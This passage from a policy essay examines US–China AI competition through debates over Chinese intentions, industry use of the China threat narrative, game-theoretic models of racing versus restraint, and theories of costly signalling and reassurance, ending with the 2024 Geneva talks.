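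The main challenge comes from David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan, whose study of three Chinese phrases found China to be a status quo power with limited aims. Their sources, which are more public than Doshi's, were the Party's newspaper *People's Daily*, its magazine *Qiushi*, and speeches by Xi and other senior officials. *What China Doesn't Want* (Kang, Wong and Chan 2025) reports a quantitative analysis of 176 speeches in which Xi mentioned the United States between 2012 and 2024, with cooperation as the dominant theme. They also read 290 speeches by Xi and two of his foreign ministers, in Chinese and in English, and found no stated desire to be a hegemon that sets global rules alone.

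Americans often cite the phrase "the East is rising and the West is declining" as a sign of Chinese ambition. Kang and colleagues found it in only 32 *People's Daily* articles, and read it as a description of a trend rather than a goal. China Leadership Monitor's *Chinese Views of U.S. Decline*, a study of Chinese sources from around 2021, found no open source that directly and unambiguously quoted Xi using the phrase. It did find that a vice foreign minister said in July 2021 that the United States was still the most powerful country.

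They also offer some evidence from China's conduct. China gave up the peak of Mount Baekdu and more than 500 square kilometres of nearby territory to North Korea in the 1960s, and signed treaties fixing its borders with Vietnam in 1999 and 2000. It does not claim nearly 4 million square kilometres that the Qing dynasty once ruled. These are better evidence than speeches because a state loses something valuable when it gives up land. But China was much weaker when it reached the settlements with North Korea and Vietnam, so they are less useful for predicting what it will do now.

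The Asan Forum's *The Persistent, Soaring Ambitions of Xi Jinping's "New Era"* draws on many of the same kinds of publication and reaches a conclusion closer to Doshi's. It relies on Xi's report to the Party Congress of October 2017, three months after the AI plan. The report set the goal that by the middle of the century China would lead in "comprehensive national power", the Party's measure of combined economic, military and diplomatic strength. The official English version says "a global leader", which some readers have taken to allow for several leaders. The paper rejects that reading, arguing that China already ranks itself second and would be unlikely to work for three more decades to stay there.

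That argument is sensible and doesn't depend on English articles. A search for three phrases about struggle, decline and replacement could easily miss an ambition stated in terms of national power. But that ambition is also compatible with what Kang and his colleagues found, because a country can want to be the strongest without wanting to write everyone else's rules. The two sides partly disagree about which of these aims would count as displacing the United States.

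Doshi was among the critics who replied in *International Security*. *We want to know what China wants*, an Australian commentary on the dispute in Pearls and Irritations, reports that his letter raises questions about method. It also reports that the critics accuse Kang and his colleagues of picking evidence that makes it easy to mistake a lack of evidence for an aim for proof that the aim doesn't exist. This is a serious problem for the result about hegemony, because an expansionist China would have had little reason to admit its aims in any of the 290 speeches.

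In another of the letters, Jamie Gruffydd-Jones, a scholar of Chinese politics, makes the simpler objection that the article reports what China says it wants. The article's defence is that Beijing teaches schoolchildren the same message, which shows at least what it wants its people to believe. Gruffydd-Jones answers that a government may not itself believe what it wants its people to believe.

The newsletter Pekingnology makes a stronger case for taking the schoolbooks seriously. It argues that a government that has taught 1.4 billion people that it has no wish to dominate others will find it awkward to do so openly. That awkwardness is real but probably slight, because the Party controls the schoolbooks and could describe almost any action as defensive. The newsletter also asks why analysts treat friendly Chinese statements as lies and hostile ones as the truth. Analysts have good reason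 to treat them differently if peaceful governments seldom make hostile statements. They still have to show that this is so, since talk of national greatness, for example, is common everywhere.

Minran Liu of the University of Queensland, who wrote the Australian commentary, asks those who believe that China seeks dominance what evidence would change their minds. Liu worries about analysts who treat Chinese weapons, Chinese anger at American weapons and Chinese fear of containment all as proof of the same ambition. Doshi's method at least allows for an answer to Liu's question, since he would have to give up his conclusion if Chinese institutions and conduct did not match the texts.

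### Who says China is racing to AGI?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk at the University of Cambridge, thinks Americans have largely invented the most alarming version of China's AI ambitions. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he criticises as fiction the story that the two countries are racing towards a decisive strategic advantage. But Amadori and colleagues quote him as finding it plausible that AI could eventually let a leader keep its lead indefinitely.

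*When the Chips Are Down*, a study that Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues completed in April 2026, examines how American technology companies and investors used the story. One of them drew on it for the Transformer article, which gives these examples among others:

| Year | Who invoked China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI | Billions in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook | Freedom to innovate in areas such as facial recognition |
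| 2024 | A campaign funded by the investors Andreessen Horowitz | Defeat of a California bill on safety testing |
| 2025 | Alexandr Wang of Scale AI | A five-point plan to win the "AI war" |

Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed public money to keep up, the *New Yorker* reported. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Altman's claim that a Chinese programme existed was easier to check than an opinion about China's ambitions would have been. Seven years later, the congressional commission used the same comparison when it proposed an American programme.

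After these warnings, the Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI won a $249 million defence contract, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. When the White House asked for advice on the 2025 Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and tied it to every policy it proposed.

This shows that the story was useful to companies, but they would also have reason to repeat a true warning if it helped them sell things. Transformer itself dates American fears of losing an AI race to China's 2017 plan. Companies also drew opposite conclusions from the rivalry, as Anthropic and Nvidia did about selling chips to China, so it is hard to see which part of the industry could have written Washington's China policy. A fairer conclusion is that companies kept amplifying a worry officials already had, and that some added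 claims of a race to AGI for which they had little evidence.

The article also declares an interest. Its publisher's main funder is the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which the article lists among the organisations that shaped the Biden administration's views on AGI.

China's "AI Plus" policy of 2025 never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and the new five-year plan mentions AGI only as something to explore. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The government has not gathered the country's computing power in one place. According to Transformer, a serious state effort to build AGI by the methods that American companies favour would require this. Some leading Chinese scientists doubt those methods. Zhu Songchun, who directs a Beijing institute devoted to general AI, believes that a true AGI would need a body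 that can act in the physical world.

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called it the company's primary objective. These statements are evidence against the view that China is not racing to build AGI, but Transformer argues that the companies spend too little to be racing. It compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft has invested in OpenAI.

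But Zhipu is a young company, while Microsoft is one of the richest in the world. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI infrastructure over three years. Although most of that will serve ordinary customers, and American companies are spending hundreds of billions, the sum is far too large to dismiss as talk.

China's low spending is also hard to interpret while the United States restricts its supply of chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so it would make little sense for them to rely entirely on scale. They might choose differently if they could buy what they wanted. An American planner therefore can't tell from today's budgets how much of the low spending reflects a lack of interest in AGI and how much reflects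 a lack of means.

China's lack of a central government programme is also weak evidence that it isn't pursuing AGI, because the United States has no such programme either. Washington has not pooled America's computing power, yet several American companies are pursuing AGI. China could also pursue it through Alibaba and DeepSeek, even with a five-year plan focused on factories and hospitals.

The evidence still favours Ó hÉigeartaigh's side of the argument about the Chinese state. China's published plans for 2025 and 2026 focus on applying AI, and nobody who claims that Beijing is running a crash programme has pointed to a document, budget or facility that shows it. Rendall and colleagues say that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". The "yet" is sensible because Beijing could quickly adopt the companies' goal if it came to believe that AGI was close.

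### The complaint that Washington is too relaxed

Other Americans think their government takes Chinese ambitions too lightly. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) complain that the 2025 Action Plan "lacks geopolitical perspective". By their count, the plan mentions China only twice, and neither passage discusses the political goals Beijing might pursue with AI. They have the same objection to the November 2025 National Security Strategy, which emphasises economics. The strategy from Trump's first term, by contrast, treated China as one of the main powers trying to overturn the existing order.

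They are right that the plan contains little about what China wants. It calls for global dominance without describing China's purpose, so it gives American officials no help in deciding which Chinese actions to worry about.

Dodge and Hochberg write that China's "intentions are clear", and infer them mostly from its conduct, including investment in military technology, preparations to invade Taiwan and a record of evading trade agreements. Kang and his colleagues reach the opposite conclusion but also call China's aims "unambiguous". Dodge and Hochberg saw Beijing's July 2025 proposal for international cooperation on AI as part of China's plan. They believe that China would cheat on any agreement while Americans obeyed it, and that China wants to slow everyone else down because it is behind.

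The second reason is plausible, but a government that is behind would want limits on AI just as much whether it was frightened or ambitious. The article's closer analysis of the Chinese offer describes a proposed new organisation as a bid to set the rules. According to a note in the article, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this analysis, and the section's ideas came out of a conversation with the model.

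Some American officials and advocates, as well as think tanks, are suspicious of Chinese offers. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation on AI regulation. The head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, said that American lawmakers who called for more regulation were "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign against data centres. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. At about the same time, though, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI, and that Bessent would lead the American side.

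## How declarations can feed a spiral of mutual fear

A government that distrusts its rival's plans must decide how to respond. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a simple model of that decision. Suppose two states must each choose whether to race, by building the most powerful AI they can as fast as they can, or hold back. Neither knows what the other will choose. The table shows how much one state values each outcome, using invented numbers that are the same for the other state.

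| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | −2 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

Both states prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. Racing alone brings a lead, but the expense and danger make it slightly less attractive. The worst outcome for either state is to hold back while the other races.

Let p be the probability, in one state's judgement, that the other will hold back. On average, its two options are then worth:

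Holding back: 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2

Racing: 2p + 1(1 − p) = p + 1

If the other state holds back, a state scores 3 by holding back too and 2 by racing, so restraint gains it one point. If the other state races, it scores −2 by holding back and 1 by racing, so restraint loses it three points. If p is the probability that the other state holds back, restraint is at least as good as racing when 5p − 2 ≥ p + 1, which means p must be at least 0.75, or odds of three to one. Two states that both prefer mutual restraint can easily end up racing because neither is confident enough that the other will hold back.

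### Two ways for words to start a race

A declared aim can lower one state's trust in the other. Suppose a planner puts p, the probability that the rival will hold back, at 0.80. Holding back is then worth 2.0 and racing 1.8, so the planner will advise holding back. If a speech by the rival lowers p to 0.70, holding back is worth 1.5 and racing 1.7, so the planner will advise racing, even though the planner still thinks the rival will probably hold back.

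The two planners in the earlier Bayesian example would now disagree about policy as well as probabilities. Suppose security-seeking states hold back and expansionist ones race. After hearing the same boast, the planner who thinks such boasts are common puts p at 0.78 and holds back, while the planner who thinks they are rare puts it at 0.57 and races.

Declarations can also make losing seem worse without changing anyone's view of the rival. If holding back while the rival races is worth −7 instead of −2, the average payoff from holding back becomes 10p − 7. The threshold then rises to 8/9, or about 0.89, so a planner who still puts p at 0.80 now races.

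Statements that raise the stakes often come from a planner's own side. Vice President J.D. Vance, according to Lawfare, has worried about what would happen if America paused AI development. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of their own systems, much as people who believed "Better dead than Red" during the Cold War preferred the risk of nuclear war to defeat.

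An exercise by the American research organisation RAND offers some support for this mechanism. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes how participants responded to an imaginary crisis over advanced AI in a discussion led by a simulated national security adviser. Those who believed that the first country to develop advanced AI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. But a role-playing exercise is only modest evidence of what a real government would do.

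A slogan about what AI dominance would bring can make it seem more important abroad too. A Chinese official who hears Trump say that whoever wins AI wins may learn nothing about Trump but decide that he is right. Wang Li, the defence engineer who wrote in 2017 that backward countries fall under the control of others, had already drawn much the same conclusion from American military programmes.

A state may even race because of what it expects its rival to believe. Suppose Beijing knows that its 2017 plan is harmless, but sees a 30 per cent chance that the plan has frightened Washington into racing. Beijing's estimate of p, the probability that Washington holds back, can then be no higher than 0.70. That is below the original threshold, so Beijing races even though it thinks Washington has no hostile aims.

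Once both states are racing, each has what looks like proof that its fear of the other was justified, and neither can see that the other would have held back if it had felt more confident.

All this depends on both states preferring mutual restraint to any other outcome. If racing alone is worth 4 instead of 2, a state does better by racing no matter what the other does, and trust will not stop it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both would be better off if they both held back. A declaration that makes victory sound too rewarding could push a government into that game. In 2025, RAND published a prisoner's dilemma model of the race to AGI. It compares the benefits that governments expect from moving first with the risks they perceive, including war and the loss of control over AI.

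Real governments also choose more than once, and can hold back a little or a lot. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) therefore models the American and Chinese paths to AGI as a series of interactions. Repeated interaction lets a state notice the other side's restraint and return it, but also gives it more occasions to take offence.

### How bad would racing be?

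Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply a game of this kind to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. They accept two assumptions that advocates of racing usually make: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that if these assumptions are true, racing is a terrible idea.

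If superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear weapons, the rival would have reason to attack American data centres before America finished building it. The makers of a system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces might not survive losing control of it. Controlling it would also give a company or part of the security services enough power to make a coup at home much easier. Katzke and Futerman conclude that winning the race could destroy the democracy that Americans were trying to protect.

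In the paper's game, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. The printed table gives 0 to a state that races alone and 2 to one that holds back alone, which contradicts the paper's text. With those two payoffs swapped, holding back earns a state eight points more than racing if the other state holds back, and one point less if the other races. Holding back is therefore the better choice when the chance that the other state will hold back is above 1/9, or about 0.11.

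Each state would hold back even if it was fairly sure that the other was racing. Few speeches could lower trust enough to change that. To bring the threshold back up to 0.89, holding back while the other races would have to be worth −63. Some officials who equate second place with permanent subjection might accept such a value. Katzke and Futerman could reply that losing control of a superintelligence would be just as bad, so those officials should also give racing a much lower value.

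Their own worked example shows how beliefs can still matter. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. If it put the chance of China building at only 5 per cent, it would hold back. A Chinese declaration that raised the American estimate from 5 to 20 per cent would therefore change the decision.

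Katzke and Futerman also think American talk has given China and Russia good reason to worry. They cite, for example, Dario Amodei's 2024 essay, in which he hoped democracies could turn military superiority in AI into an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. But they say most American policymakers want a general technological lead, which need not involve a race to superintelligence. The State Council's 2017 plan and the 2025 Action Plan are also about general leads, so the very low threshold may not apply to the race those documents describe.

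Rendall and colleagues reach a similar recommendation without assuming that governments understand superintelligence. They think many policymakers will dismiss it as science fiction. They see three dangers in a race: America might lose, the race might cause a war, or humanity might lose control of AI. They fear that Washington could "goad Beijing into a contest" by describing a race that China has not joined.

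This fear doesn't fit well with the payoffs in *The Manhattan Trap*. With a threshold of 0.11, Beijing would race only if it was almost nine-tenths certain that America was racing. But a Chinese government that dismissed the dangers of superintelligence would see less value in restraint. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, with the other payoffs unchanged, the threshold would rise to 0.5. American rhetoric is therefore most likely to provoke a government that doesn't take those dangers seriously.

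Rendall and colleagues are less worried than Katzke and Futerman about an attack on data centres. They find it hard to imagine either country starting a war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. That could change if one country's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. Any fight over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would also be more dangerous during an AI race.

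Experts disagree about how much the loser of an AGI race would suffer, and *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents several views. James Fearon, a political scientist, doubts that AGI could find and destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons, partly because nobody could test such an attack in the real world and the defender could use decoys. If Fearon is right, coming second is bad but survivable, and the threshold should be closer to 0.75 than 0.89.

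Karl Mueller, a contributor to the same volume, points out that governments act on what they believe, so a country that wrongly expected its rival to achieve a disarming strike might still attack first. Official boasts about overwhelming advantage could be dangerous even if AI never provides that advantage. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when neither side knows what the other has. She would prefer a faster and more open race. Miles Brundage replies that speed itself makes companies and countries cut corners on safety. A race also gives both governments strong reasons for secrecy, so Kreps's combination of speed and openness looks hard to achieve.

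### From AlphaGo to the chip controls

The game shows how a spiral could start. Whether declarations have started one between the United States and China has to be judged from the historical record, which documents the order of events much better than it documents motives.

The earliest link in the spiral runs from American successes in 2016 to China's AI plan of July 2017, and some of it is documented. The most cited of the 140 articles examined in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* was published in 2016 with support from a military research fund, and concluded that AlphaGo's methods could revolutionise commanders' decisions. Gregory Allen and Elsa Kania found considerable similarities between the Chinese plan and the White House's 2016 AI reports, in both broad objectives and policy details.

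Jinghan Zeng infers from this that American success created a sense of insecurity that compelled China to react. But the similarities are better evidence of copying than of fear. AlphaGo was also a laboratory's achievement rather than a government's declaration, so China might have wanted to catch up even if the White House had published nothing.

There is better evidence for the next link, in which a government cites a rival's declared aim as part of its case for a restriction. When the Commerce Department announced the export controls of October 2022, Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary responsible for export administration, said that China sought to become a world leader in AI by 2030 and was using its computing capabilities for surveillance and military modernisation.

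This doesn't prove that the aim caused the restriction. Officials often collect reasons for a decision after making it, and Kendler's remarks about surveillance and the military would have supported the controls even without the 2030 goal. The State Council had also announced that goal more than five years earlier. But the controls would have been harder to explain to the public if China had never said it wanted to lead.

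Williams (2025), who worked at a research centre of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, also presents American policy since 2022 as a response to Xi's ambition, and notes that Xi called technology the "front line and main battlefield of international competition". However, he is explaining the policy from outside government, and he believes the ambition is real, so on his account Washington was responding to an accurate reading of Xi.

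Fear of AGI spread among American officials only after ChatGPT's release in November, too late to explain the October controls. But it may help explain why the controls were later tightened, because Transformer reports that American policy then settled on chips as a chokepoint for slowing China.

### Answers to the controls

The clearest exchange of restrictions came in December 2024. On 2 December the US Commerce Department extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory and added 140 organisations to the Entity List. The next day China's commerce ministry banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are useful in making electronics or weapons. The timing leaves little doubt that China was retaliating. Each side could see exactly what the other had done, without having to interpret a strategy document. China suspended the ban in November 2025 during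 a trade truce.

China's drive to make its own chips is harder to place in the sequence. The government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the main American controls, so the controls can't have caused the drive, though they probably intensified it. The fund began a third phase in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan, and Chinese companies have since ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips. How much of either China would have chosen without the controls is guesswork.

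ChatGPT also alarmed Beijing. In *ChatGPT as a security threat*, Zeng (2025) writes that China worried about losing ground to the United States and that a chatbot might spread ideas that threatened the Communist Party's rule. The government responded by regulating generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) while trying to improve Chinese models.

This reaction only partly fits the game. China was restraining its own companies while racing the United States, because it feared its citizens' chatbots as well as America's. An American analyst who saw only the push for better models would miss the restraints. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that the balance between growth and control has moved in cycles since 2017, following China's view of its own technological and economic position. If so, a Chinese success or failure may change China's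 policy more than any American speech.

Zeng argues that the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek then caused anxiety in the United States and pushed the race into a more intense phase. American technology shares did fall sharply on 27 January 2025, and Trump called DeepSeek's model a wake-up call. But four days earlier, Trump had signed the order that led to the 2025 Action Plan, so the anxiety did not produce the plan. It may have influenced the plan's wording, which officials wrote over the following six months.

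China faced a similar shock from an American company in April 2026, when Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws on its own. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (2026), Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, warned that such breakthroughs and the growing power of a few technology companies might intensify geopolitical competition. Anthropic had described what its product could do without declaring a national aim.

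Xiao gives a Chinese account of the whole spiral. She writes that "Made in China 2025" (an industrial plan), the Belt and Road Initiative and heavy investment in technology made Washington fear for its leadership. Washington responded with investment screening, export controls and the Entity List, which China saw as containment. Her account includes declared aims on both sides, since "Made in China 2025" was a published plan and she also cites American talk of winning, but most of the steps she describes are government actions.

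The latest tightening, the Commerce Department's rule on chips in foreign data centres, came on Monday 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The two leaders still reached their understanding on human control of military decisions, whereas a simple spiral would predict a cancelled meeting or prompt retaliation. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", according to AsiaOne. He also said in the interview that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

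Bessent does not tie the rule to a Chinese declaration in his account. The rule also followed a scandal involving Nvidia, after which he had spoken of differences between his department and Commerce over chip restrictions. A Chinese official could reasonably have read the timing as pressure on Xi, but the timing might equally reflect an argument inside the American government that happened to end that week.

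The United States and China seem to fear somewhat different things. Zeng's study of military articles contrasts American worries about losing the race with Chinese writers' concern with narrowing a gap. A state that thinks it is behind may see holding back as accepting its position permanently, while one that thinks it is ahead may see a rival's attempt to catch up as an attempt to overtake. Each can then alarm the other with a policy that it considers modest.

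### Can either side see the other's fear?

A spiral would be easier to stop if people recognised that their own country frightened others. Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek studied this through parallel survey experiments on the Chinese and American publics. *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024) reports their evidence of security-dilemma thinking in both countries.

The usual remedy is to ask people to put themselves in the other side's position. Kertzer and his colleagues found that scholars had expected too much of this exercise. Its effect depended on what people already believed, and it could backfire, plausibly because people carry their beliefs about the other side into the exercise. An American who thinks China wants to dominate the world may imagine the view from Beijing as a more detailed version of that same ambition.

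Officials set export controls, and they may think differently from the public. They also work in groups, which may make matters worse. In a large experiment that Kertzer ran with other colleagues, groups initially judged an adversary to be more resolute than individuals did, and new information changed their minds less. The experiment measured perceived resolve, which is not the same as hostility, but if a committee's first impression of China came from a slide about dominating AI by 2030, later evidence might do little to change it.

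Abbe (2026), writing for American defence officials, warns that trying to see things from the other side's perspective can amplify a conflict. She thinks it is still necessary, but that each country brings different biases to it. American observers tend to assume that others think as they do, while Chinese observers tend to see the relationship as adversarial. She recommends training people to think more flexibly. If she is right about the biases, an American official might assume that Beijing will recognise "dominance" as a campaign slogan, while a Chinese official takes it as a threat.

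### Other explanations for the race

The record suggests that actions have mattered more than declarations. AlphaGo, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Claude Mythos each alarmed people in the other country, and none was a government statement. China retaliated within a day of the December 2024 controls but took no comparable measure after the 2025 Action Plan was published. The October 2022 controls are the best evidence that a declared aim influenced a rival, though the aim was one reason for them among several.

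But declarations may also influence officials slowly, by giving them a fixed view of a rival's aims that they use to interpret each new chip rule or model. This influence would leave few traces in the public record, so historians may find more evidence of it when the archives open.

Competition between companies could also sustain the race. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two races, one between a handful of firms and one between the superpowers, and says that neither is under much control. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. They compete with each other for customers and would probably spend much of this even if China had no AI industry. If so, either government would have to restrain its own companies before it could hold back.

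The two races also intensify each other. In May 2026 Trump postponed an executive order on voluntary government reviews of advanced models. He said America was leading China and that he didn't "want to do anything that's going to get in the way". Politico, which Ferguson cites, attributed the delay to opposition from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. On 2 June Trump signed a weaker version that asks some companies to submit powerful models 30 days before release.

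Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let America give up part of it for safety. Trump was treating the lead as a reason not to make that trade. This is perhaps the most direct evidence that race talk weakens restraint, but the restraint was domestic and the talk came from the president himself, so the effect did not depend on a message from Beijing.

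A more basic objection is that the two countries may not be running the same race. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, rejects the idea of a single finishing line in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, January 2026), whose subtitle says that neither country can achieve true dominance in technology. He writes that American companies control about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 per cent. Kulacki (2025) makes a similar point about goals in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, criticising the American story that whoever builds a superintelligence first will dominate the world.

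If Beijing mainly wants AI in factories and hospitals, it loses little when an American company reaches AGI first, provided it can still get enough chips. Its payoff from holding back alone would then be well above −2, and it would need less trust to do so. But the chips used to train a frontier model can also run a hospital's software, so the export controls Washington uses to try to win the race to AGI also threaten China's position in the contest to deploy AI.

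In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five races, including races to innovate, to bring AI into the economy and national security organisations, and to shape the technology the rest of the world uses. American and Chinese goals conflict in the last of these. Under its 2025 Action Plan, the United States wants other countries to adopt complete American systems, while Chinese developers offer them free models. Different goals therefore reduce the rivalry without removing it, and the two governments can still frighten each other.

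The least comfortable explanation is that one or both sides are expansionist, though an expansionist state can also be afraid. Williams sees a Chinese leadership that has organised its economic agenda around dominating technology, and a contest in which neither country can risk relenting. Van Jackson, in Security in Context's *How to Disrupt Feedback Loops of War in Beijing and Washington*, doubts that either government's intentions are defensive. He still takes feedback loops seriously as an immediate cause of war, but traces the confrontation to deeper causes such as nationalism in both countries.

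An expansionist state has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, so it races however much it trusts its rival. From outside, a race against such a state looks the same as one between two frightened states that misjudged each other. In both cases, each government builds, restricts and accuses the other of starting the race. The difference would appear only if one state became confident that its rival had stopped, because a security-seeking state would then slow down while an expansionist one would press ahead. Neither Washington nor Beijing has yet held back enough for the other to tell which kind of state it faces.

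## How states signal restraint, and when it is believed

A government willing to hold back must still convince its rival of that, and the easiest way to try is to say so. On 22 July 2017, two days after China's State Council released its AI plan, Xinhua quoted Li Meng, a vice minister of science and technology, as saying that China's push in AI was "not aimed at challenging the international status of certain countries". Li said the plan reflected the government's view of where Chinese science and technology were heading and met the country's social and economic needs.

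Li may have been sincere, but the denial was no better as evidence than Xi's later ones, because an expansionist China would have made it too. Li also addressed only the plan's purpose. In the translation by Creemers and colleagues, the plan sets out to build China's "first-mover advantage", which two countries can't both have. If the plan worked, America's standing would fall whether or not Beijing intended it.

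The plan itself also worked against the reassurance. On the same day, Reuters' *China aims to become world leader in AI, challenges US dominance* (2017) presented the plan as a challenge to the United States. It made the same mistake as Caixin Global's headline, giving 2025 as the date by which China meant to lead the world.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

A costly signal is an act that a state with hostile aims would find too expensive or risky to imitate. The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of cost in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A state sinks costs when it spends something it can't recover, whatever happens next, for example by mobilising troops. It ties its hands when it exposes itself to a penalty only if it breaks its word, for example by making a public promise that voters would punish it for breaking.

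In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands with a public promise to fight, but this also raises the risk of war because they can't easily back down. Fearon was writing about threats, though, and voters may not enforce a promise of restraint in the same way. An American president who broke a promise to go easy on China, for example, might well become more popular.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out the theory of reassurance in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). A reassuring act has to be safe enough for a security-seeking state to risk, since its rival may be dangerous. It also has to make an expansionist state give up more than it would gain by pretending to be peaceful.

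The payoffs in the earlier racing game show why the second condition is hard to meet. Suppose two countries are racing, which gives each a payoff of 1, and one of them could get the other to hold back by making a convincing gesture. A security-seeking state would then hold back too and get 3, so it gains 2 from being believed. An expansionist state would keep racing alone and get 4, so it gains 3. Either type will make the gesture if doing so lowers its payoff by 1, but only the expansionist will if it lowers its payoff by 2.5.

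In this example, the expansionist is always willing to accept a larger loss than the security-seeking state, so a gesture can identify the security-seeking state only if the expansionist loses more by making it. Giving up weapons that are mainly useful for attack can meet this condition, since a state that never planned to attack loses little by it. If a security-seeking state loses 1 by making the gesture and an expansionist loses 3.5, only the security-seeking state will make it.

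Kydd's main example is the end of the Cold War. Under the 1987 missile treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, while inspectors from each country watched the other. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops. He also said he would withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, which removed tanks that a leader planning to invade Western Europe would have needed.

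A signal can still work if some expansionists copy it. In the Bayesian example, the more suspicious planner hears a boast and concludes that 24 of every 42 boasting states are security-seeking, a probability of 0.57, but will hold back only if the probability is at least 0.75. If all 24 then make a costly gesture, the planner can hold back as long as no more than 8 of the 18 expansionists make it too, because 24 out of 32 is 0.75. If 9 do, the probability falls to about 0.73 and the planner races.

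### How people read costly signals

The theory assumes that the state receiving a signal notices its cost and draws the right conclusion. Kai Quek tested this in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016), with experiments in which some participants could pay to signal their resolve and others decided how to respond. Senders used the signal much as the theory predicts, but receivers gave it less weight than they should have, which Quek calls a sender-receiver gap. A government might therefore make a painful concession, expect its rival to be impressed, and take the lack of a response as proof of bad faith.

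Politicians may be better at this than Quek's participants. For *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018), Keren Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon presented members of Israel's parliament with a hypothetical crisis. Public threats and military mobilisation both made the politicians think a state was more resolved. The size of the effect depended on their general views about foreign policy, while their military or political experience made little difference.

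*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2020) studied reassurance through two survey experiments that asked Americans about the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted inspections and limits on enriching uranium. Doves, who trusted Iran more to begin with, were the most likely to take its concessions as a sign of good intentions. Hawks, whom Iran most needed to persuade, changed their minds least, so the signal pushed the two groups further apart.

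Under Bayes' rule, two observers can start with the same belief, see the same concession and reach different conclusions. Suppose a hawk and a dove both think that 24 of 42 possible rivals are security-seeking and 18 are expansionist, and the rival makes a concession that every security-seeking state would make. The dove thinks only 2 of the 18 expansionists would make it too, so the dove's estimate that the rival is security-seeking rises from 0.57 to 0.92. The hawk thinks all 18 would, and stays at 0.57. They disagree about what an expansionist would be willing to give up, and the concession can't show who is right. Caspar Weinberger could explain away Soviet concessions by assuming, like the hawk, that an expansionist would make them too.

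Findings about how the American public judges Iran may not apply to how the National Security Council judges China, a much stronger country. But the later history of the Iran deal matters for anyone weighing an American promise, because the deal did not bind the next president. Trump withdrew from it in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying.

### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

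American and Chinese officials held their governments' first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

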